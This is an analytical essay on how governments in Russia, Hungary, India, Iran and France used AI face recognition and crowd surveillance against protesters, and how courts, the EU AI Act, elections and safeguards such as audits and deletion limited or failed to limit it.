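Police first used the system mainly to find people after they had protested. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. A week later officers arrested him there, and he later won a case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights. Police soon used the same method against crowds. In January and February 2021, when supporters of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny demonstrated across the country, police detained more than 11,000 people, many of them roughly and on camera. At the next large protest, on 21 April, Moscow's police detained only about 30 people on the day, according to the monitoring group OVD-Info,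 while police in St Petersburg detained more than 800 and used stun guns. Over the following days Moscow officers went to protesters' homes, in some cases with pictures from street cameras.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police began using face recognition to detain people before any protest took place. On the Russia Day holiday that June, they stopped dozens of activists and journalists entering the metro. Officers told some that the face-recognition system had flagged them, took them to a police station, warned them against joining illegal gatherings and released most of them a few hours later. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played a part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, mostly in 2021, before this preventive use became common.

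Police already had these people on file. Their task was to find a known person among millions of passengers and hold that person for an afternoon, not to predict who might become an opponent. Some activists tried make-up designed to confuse the cameras, but an ordinary officer can easily spot a passenger wearing it.

Large protests in Russia almost ceased after 2022, and the cameras were only one of the causes. In March 2022 parliament made spreading "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Police detained some 15,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Hundreds of thousands of Russians then left the country, including many of those most likely to protest. Demonstrations also died out in cities with far fewer cameras than Moscow, which suggests that the prison terms and arrests caused most of the decline.

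The cameras may have mattered more for how repression looked. An officer who visits a protester's home a week after a march attracts no crowd and provides no news footage. That makes repression less likely to bring out more protesters, as an attack on protesters did in Dhaka. Visiting a home is also easier for officers than firing on a march, so fewer of them have a reason to refuse.

Even in Moscow, people sometimes gathered in public despite the surveillance cameras. After Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, thousands queued at his funeral, presumably knowing that police could trace them, and some chanted against the war. Police mostly stood by but later traced a few of the mourners.

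### Budapest Pride

Hungary passed a law letting police use face recognition against protesters, but they hardly used it. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's parliamentary majority banned public events that breached an earlier law against showing homosexuality to children. The obvious target was the annual Pride march in Budapest. Police could use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. Attendees risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and organisers risked up to a year in prison.

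Police banned the Budapest Pride march. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, replied that it was now a city event and needed no permission. On 28 June, an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 people marched past extra cameras on lampposts along the route. The previous record was about 35,000. Many came because of the ban, including people who had never attended a Pride march.

In July the police announced that they would not pursue the participants. They had a plausible excuse, since the mayor's declaration had left people unsure whether the event was legal. Fining 100,000 people the maximum would also have required a separate case for each and imposed about €50 million in penalties, less than a year before an election. Prosecutors pursued the organisers instead. In January 2026 they charged Karácsony, whom they could identify without face recognition because he had marched at the front.

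The episode shows that how well cameras deter protest depends heavily on what people expect to happen once they are identified. Hungarians knew about the cameras just as Muscovites did, but they risked a fine that they could reasonably doubt the government would collect. A Muscovite in 2022 risked a prison sentence and had seen others receive one.

Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won a two-thirds majority, enough to change the constitution. The march did not directly cause this. Magyar had kept away from it and campaigned mostly on corruption, public services and the cost of living. But the surveillance powers that Orbán's government had spent years acquiring did not keep it in office, because voters could still remove it by secret ballot.

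### Whether AI replaced force

| State and period | AI or surveillance used | When police used it | What else the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, July 2026 | Face matching, camera van, drones | During the protest | Tear gas, pellet guns, batons | The minister resigned |
| India, October 2026 | Monitored messaging groups, July's face matches | Beforehand | Mass detention, closed stations, internet cuts | Small, scattered protests |
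| Iran, 2023–2026 | Street cameras | After each offence | Mass killing, internet blackout | The regime survived |
| Russia, from 2021 | Metro and street cameras | Afterwards, then beforehand | Prison terms, mass arrests | Large protests almost ceased |
| Hungary, 2025 | Power to match faces | Not used against the marchers | A ban, threatened fines | Record turnout |

AI did not defeat a large protest without detention or force in any of these cases. Protest fell in Russia and in Delhi in October, but police in both places had also detained thousands of people. People disobeyed in large numbers when police relied mostly on cameras, or the fear of them, to enforce Iran's dress code and Hungary's ban on Pride.

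The technology is still useful to rulers. In Moscow, and to some extent in Delhi, it let police replace open violence with quieter coercion at another time and place, though the total amount of coercion did not clearly fall. Andirin and colleagues found that foreign governments punish reactive repression but overlook preventive repression, so a ruler gains something by having people arrested at the airport instead of in the square.

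Iran shows the limit of substituting quiet methods for violence. These methods work on hundreds of activists, or on a few thousand people for a day, but not on millions who have lost their fear at the same time. The Iranian government then returned to violence, which it could do because its forces obeyed. A government with similar cameras but a less obedient army would have been in the position of Sheikh Hasina, who lost power in Bangladesh after the army refused to suppress protests.

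### Whether elections made the difference

Hungary and Russia are the clearest contrast. Both governments had cameras, a law against unwelcome gatherings and years of practice in weakening their opponents. But Hungary's government had to face voters within ten months of the march, which probably discouraged it from fining the marchers. Voters eventually removed it from office, regardless of what the cameras had recorded. Russians could not do the same because their rulers had jailed or excluded every serious challenger.

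Hungary also differed from Russia in other ways that matter. It belongs to the European Union, which was withholding money from it over rule-of-law concerns. Hungary was not at war, and a €500 fine is a mild threat by Russian standards. With only one case of this kind, nobody can measure how much the election contributed.

India complicates the contrast, because it holds competitive elections and still detained thousands of peaceful people. The prospect of a vote may have restrained the government less there because the next general election is not due until 2029. More importantly, the protest was about the electoral rolls. If the protesters are right that the commissioner allowed names to be wrongly removed or added, the government was suppressing people trying to keep elections fair. Otherwise, voters can still punish the government for how it treated the protesters. People outside the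 commission can't easily tell whether the claim is true, and peaceful protest is one way to force an answer.

Elections therefore limited how much surveillance could help a government when nobody could use it to interfere with the vote. Orbán's government pointed cameras at a march, and he accepted the result when he lost the election. The outcome might have been very different if he had rejected the result and used the same cameras against people who came out to defend it.

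### The spread of the tools

Many other governments are buying similar equipment. Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* cites a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. The equipment includes face recognition, number-plate readers and the control rooms that combine them. Chinese firms and banks supplied or financed much of it. Governments usually justify the spending as a way to fight crime, but the researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduced it. They also found that cameras were clustered in districts where opposition parties organise or where people have protested.

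Democracies buy surveillance technology too. *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’*, a survey published in October 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, takes its country examples of face recognition from Brazil, the United Kingdom, and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. Its examples of spyware include Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Greece and the US immigration agency. Other chapters cover social media monitoring and devices that copy the contents of a phone.

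Spending figures show how much governments want these systems but don't measure what the systems achieve. Bencherif thinks they achieve a great deal, because people who know about the cameras will stay at home and the state will rarely have to punish anyone. Muscovites did mostly stay at home, but this followed thousands of arrests. In Budapest, people knew about the cameras but did not expect to be punished, and they turned out in record numbers.

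## Whether violence can be prevented without suppressing peaceful opposition

The four views disagree most often about whether police can prevent violence without suppressing peaceful opposition. If they cannot, AI that prevents violence will also weaken the marches, strikes and elections that could otherwise restrain a government. The answer is probably different for riots, coups and assassinations.

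### What a march and a riot have in common

People who plan a march and people who plan a riot do many of the same things. They set up private message groups, hire buses, choose a meeting place and work out where the police will stand. They differ in what they mean to do when they arrive, and some have not decided. Police who act days ahead therefore have to judge people by their associates and apparent intentions.

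*France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (Mushro, 2026) describes an extreme case from Catalonia. In 2019 the movement Tsunami Democràtic built an app that worked only after an existing member had scanned a QR code. The app sorted people into small local cells and released the location of each action shortly before it began. A terrorist group might well design the same app, but the movement's manifesto told members not to respond violently even if attacked.

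Detecting a warning sign more reliably does not help much when peaceful groups show the same sign. Suppose 1,000 groups are planning large gatherings and 50 of them intend violence. If 90% of the violent groups and 80% of the peaceful ones use encrypted messages, learning that a group uses them raises the chance that it is violent from 5% to 5.6%. Buying petrol and empty bottles would be much stronger evidence. If 30% of the violent groups and 0.2% of the peaceful ones did that, about nine in ten of the groups that police found this way would be violent. But police would miss 35 of the 50 violent groups, and people who make petrol bombs tend to buy the petrol late in their preparations.

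Some violence is also unplanned. In India's Supreme Court, petitioners blamed the violence during the July protests in Delhi on police, some in civilian clothes, while the government blamed criminals who had infiltrated the site and said that more than 280 officers were seriously injured. On either account, a search of the students' messages would have found little. The only sure way to prevent such violence is to prevent the gathering, and that would rule out much peaceful politics. Chenoweth found that more than half of unarmed campaigns since 2010 had a violent fringe.

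Coups and assassinations are easier to separate from peaceful opposition than riots are. A government can watch for unauthorised tank movements by tracking its own vehicles and armouries, without monitoring anyone's opinions. Guards and weapon detectors can protect a politician without predicting who might attack. Neither method works well against riots, which have too many possible targets. Violence that grows out of crowds is therefore the hardest to prevent without suppressing peaceful opposition, and gathering in crowds is also how people without a fair vote have most often forced out long-serving dictators.

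### Who decides what counts as violence

Even an AI that detected political violence perfectly would need a definition of it, and the government usually supplies that definition. The movement Tsunami Democràtic shut down Barcelona's airport and blocked a motorway for 30 hours. Spain's Guardia Civil, a national police force, told the code-sharing site GitHub that the movement was a criminal organisation that promoted terrorist attacks, and GitHub removed the movement's app. According to Mushro, Spain then investigated the movement for terrorism until July 2024, when a procedural ruling ended the case, and no court ever convicted it of any crime.

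A government may reasonably stop people from closing an airport, but it can do that with fines and tow trucks, without the much stronger powers that come with labeling them terrorists.

France faced the same question in autumn 2026. Students began protesting on 21 September over teacher shortages, decaying school buildings and the algorithm that allocates university places. By 1 October the interior ministry counted 222 blockaded schools. On 17 October the yellow vests, a protest movement dating from 2018, joined, and the ministry counted 550,000 people across 110 marches. Protesters used a shared online map to mark roundabouts, toll booths and refineries. Mushro writes that the government's response included spyware on organisers' phones, the removal of apps, and software that scans camera footage of crowds for possible "violent events".

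Software of this last sort seems the most promising way to target violence alone, because it searches for events and does not need to identify anyone. France first allowed it in a 2023 law, which authorized a trial around the Paris Olympics and barred face recognition. The government listed eight things the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people in closed areas, people who had fallen, crowd surges, overcrowding and fires. Alerts about surges and overcrowding could save protesters' lives, since people die in crushes.

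But weapons and fires are the only items on that list that are close to violence, and any large march involves a dense, moving crowd. An official evaluation found that the software was better at noticing people in closed areas than at interpreting crowd movements. It also detects a fire only after somebody has lit it. To stop the first fire, police would need to know what people were planning, which is what the spyware was for. France's least intrusive tool can therefore speed up the response to violence, but the tool that might prevent it reads organisers' private messages.

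The limits on the cameras did not hold for long either. The 2023 law covered sporting, recreational and cultural events, not political demonstrations, and the trial was due to end in March 2025. If Mushro is right about October 2026, the government was using such software on protesters within about three years of the law. Mushro's article is an opinion piece. Defenders of the cameras would say that blockaded refineries hurt people who have no part in the dispute. That is a good reason to clear a refinery gate, but a weaker reason to let the ministry that polices a protest also decide which features of the protest are signs of violence.

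### Restraining the state as well

The French list includes burning dustbins but not beatings by police officers. A system that reliably prevented all political violence, including the state's own, would stop soldiers from shooting at crowds, police from killing prisoners, and a defeated president from using troops to stay in office.

Most dictators would be less secure under such a system. Iran's rulers survived January 2026 because their forces killed thousands of people. If those forces had been unable to shoot, the crowds could have stayed in the streets until the government offered concessions. In Dahl's terms, suppression would become much more costly, because opponents could refuse to go home without fear of being killed. On this reading, the answer to whether such a system would entrench incumbent regimes is close to no.

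An AI that reliably prevents political violence would not protect everyone, because governments can suppress people with very little visible violence. On 10 October 2026, Delhi's police detained thousands of people, reportedly without using force. Anyone building such an AI would have to decide whether an unlawful arrest counts as violence, and who determines that an arrest is unlawful.

A similar difficulty arises if a president loses an election and refuses to leave office. The first people to use force may be the officers who come to remove him, so a system that stopped whoever struck first would protect him. To avoid this, the system would need to be told who had won. The president would then have a strong incentive to capture the election commission or court that provided this information. Companies that want AI to refuse illegitimate orders face the same problem.

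Existing tools are much weaker and mostly record state violence after it happens. David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned body cameras to police in Washington, DC, and found no detectable effect on how often officers used force. One likely reason is that a recording deters an officer only if somebody might act on it.

In *Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India* (2026), a case before the Supreme Court of India, petitioners alleged that police in Delhi had fired pellet guns at students, blinding one boy, and had beaten people with sticks with nails in them. On 28 July the judges ordered the authorities to preserve all footage from street cameras, drones and body cameras, along with police radio records. Footage from cameras that police had trained on the protesters could therefore become evidence against the police. The judges also said there was a compelling case for an independent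 investigation, but gave the government time to respond before ordering one.

### Why a ruler might agree

Rulers have no obvious reason to install a system that would disobey them when they are most in danger. The main exception is a ruler who expects to be in opposition soon.

Suppose that freedom to use unlawful force is worth 1 to a party while it governs, and that being on the receiving end costs it 3 while its rivals govern. If the party expects to govern a share *p* of the time, it gains by binding everyone whenever

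3(1 − *p*) > *p*,

which means whenever *p* is below 75%. The numbers are invented, but they bring out an awkward feature of the problem. Anything that entrenches the party raises *p*, so a party that already has AI capable of keeping it in power has less reason to accept limits than it had a few years earlier.

This kind of bargain has some precedent. Tom Ginsburg, who co-wrote the study of constitutional rights to resist described earlier, argues that parties in new democracies set up strong constitutional courts as insurance, because they were unsure of winning the next election and wanted a judge who could protect them if they lost.

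Other people can also put pressure on a government that refuses. A legislature could fund police AI only if the same system logs what officers do and sends the logs to someone outside the police. Foreign lenders could set the same condition. Officers might want limits on police violence too, since a system that blocks an unlawful order to shoot spares them from choosing between prosecution and mutiny. These pressures work better on a government that needs votes, money or willing officers, and the worst governments may soon depend less on all three.

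### Glukhin and the European rules

Courts and legislatures have tried to limit the use of face recognition on protesters. The clearest ruling is *Glukhin v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in July 2023. Moscow police found a picture of Nikolay Glukhin's metro protest while monitoring the messaging app Telegram, and apparently used face recognition to identify him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of the protest. The European Court held unanimously that Russia had violated his freedom of expression and right to privacy. It said that face recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and that using it against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society.

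The ruling did nothing to restrain Russia. The Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia in 2022, and Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's later judgments. Sania and colleagues point out that a 2022 Russian law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its restrictions, and they cite a count of 141 Moscow residents whom police detained that year over protests after the metro system had identified them. The judgment matters more in the 46 countries that are still members, where lawyers can rely on it before national courts.

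The European Union's AI Act goes further than the court did. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes.

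Police can use an exception only after their country passes its own law allowing it. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, but in urgent cases police may start first if they request approval within 24 hours. The Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime.

These limits are real, but a government that wanted to monitor a protest could get around them in several ways. The ban covers only live matching, so police can record a march and identify people afterwards under looser rules. It also covers only identification, so it does not apply to French software that looks for fires and crowd surges. The terrorism exception depends on what the authorities call terrorism, and Spain applied that label to Tsunami Democràtic for years. A judge would still have to agree, but would mostly hear the police's side.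 The Act also does not apply to national security, and Barez and colleagues note that this exemption leaves room for interpretation. Hungary passed its law on face recognition at banned events after the Act came into force, and the marchers' main protection was the size of the crowd and the coming election.

### The Indian petitions

India has no law specifically on face recognition, and its data protection act contains broad exemptions for the state, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. Most of the legal argument is therefore based on the constitution. A. A. Rahim, a communist member of the upper house, asked the Supreme Court to stop the police from using the technology at peaceful assemblies until parliament authorises it.

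Rahim (2026), in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, relies on a 2017 ruling that any intrusion on privacy needs a law behind it, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. A 2022 act lets police take measurements of people they have arrested, among others, but not of a crowd. The petition also shows how police use of face recognition has grown. Delhi's police said in 2022 that they generally used it in cases involving missing people, dead bodies and heinous crimes, and treated 80% similarity as a match. By July 2026 officers at Jantar Mantar were wearing face-matching glasses and reportedly checked protesters' fingerprints with a phone app. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) adds that Rahim wants people to be able to see the data police hold on them and have it deleted.

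According to LiveLaw's *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026), the government replied that the system captures only "hardened criminals". Roy reports that, by the police's own figures, 92 of the 2,873 people they identified were linked to more than ten cases each. The government's reply also omits that the software must measure the other faces in a crowd to find a listed one, so a promise not to keep profiles of peaceful protesters does not prevent their faces from being scanned.

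The order of 28 July barred the authorities from publishing protesters' data and from taking coercive measures against students, but it did not stop the face matching. It also excluded anyone with "criminal antecedents", and the police were using their own software to identify who in the crowd had them. Since at least 25 of the software's matches were people in jail at the time, a false match could have denied an innocent student the court's protection. Within a week the judges had to clarify the order. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Supreme Court clarifies student protest order exposing flawed policing of dissent*, reports that they found it was being misused to deny students protection from arrest.

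The court has moved slowly on the surveillance itself. On 13 August it agreed to hear Rahim's petition with the others, and five days later the chief justice suggested that a committee might give an opinion first. On 3 November the court formally asked the authorities to respond to a plea against facial surveillance at protest sites. One judge asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in a public place (Jain 2026, *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*). By then police had used July's matches to decide whom to watch before the October protest.

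The Delhi High Court did even less when Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader, challenged the filming of protesters at Jantar Mantar. Bar and Bench's *Ensuring law and order, not snooping* reports that the judges asked whether the police had ever written the protest guidelines that the Supreme Court called for in 2018. On 27 July, the day after the protest ended, the government argued that the case no longer had any purpose. ThePrint's *PIL over surveillance at Jantar Mantar protest infructuous, Centre tells Delhi HC* reports that the judges told Ghosh to "let things cool down further" and bring a more general petition. If courts wait for calm, they will tend to consider surveillance only after it has served its purpose. Barez and colleagues found the same delay in Britain and Australia, where courts reviewed live face recognition at protests months after police had used it.

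### Comparing the safeguards

Five safeguards come up repeatedly in proposals to keep such systems away from peaceful opponents.

| Safeguard | What it could stop | What it needs | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Searches with no evidence against the person | Judges who sometimes refuse | Scan whole crowds, so that there is no named suspect |
| Outside control of watchlists | Listing opponents as criminals | An inspector whom the government cannot dismiss | Keep a second list |
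| Deletion of data | Later use against people who attended | Proof that no copies remain | Keep the data as evidence |
| Independent audit | Hidden errors and misuse | Full access, and someone who acts on the findings | Vague records and official secrecy |
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers becoming permanent | A legislature that might vote no | Renew the power each time |

Warrants work much better for searching one person's messages than for a camera van at the entrance to a protest. At a protest, control of the watchlist matters more than a warrant, because the list determines whom the police stop. An outside inspector with access to the prison records could have found the 25 impossible matches in Delhi before anyone acted on them.

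Audits have had the best single success, but also some of the worst failures. Of the six AI systems that Sania and colleagues compared, officials formally dismantled only Amsterdam's tool for detecting welfare fraud, after audits found bias. But the city had invited the scrutiny, and losing the tool did not threaten anyone's hold on power. In Gaza, Israel's military said that analysts verified the targets its Lavender system recommended, but investigators reported that some analysts spent only 20 seconds on each. Sania and colleagues call checks like this "symbolic safeguards" because they make a system look legitimate without constraining it.

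Technical tools can close some of the gaps. Barez and colleagues propose logs that attach a cryptographic proof to every use of a system, so that outsiders could tell if anyone had altered the record. The government would have to agree to install such a log. The log would reveal secret searches, but it could not show whether an officer who gave "public order" as the reason for a search was telling the truth.

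Deleting footage conflicts with holding the police to account. Footage that might be used to convict an officer of blinding a student also shows which students were there, and India's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to preserve both kinds of data. Moving the recordings into the court's custody would have kept the evidence while making it harder for police to reuse the images of students' faces.

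All five safeguards need courts, legislators or voters that the incumbent does not control, so they help most where entrenchment is least likely. In Russia today they would be nearly worthless. Deletion is a partial exception, because a future government cannot search records that no longer exist. The German occupiers of Amsterdam hunted for Jews using population records that the city had collected for ordinary purposes, and in 1943 Dutch resistance fighters bombed the registry to destroy them. Expiry dates have a similar but smaller advantage, because the power lapses if the legislature is deadlocked, whereas every other safeguard requires somebody to stand up to the government.
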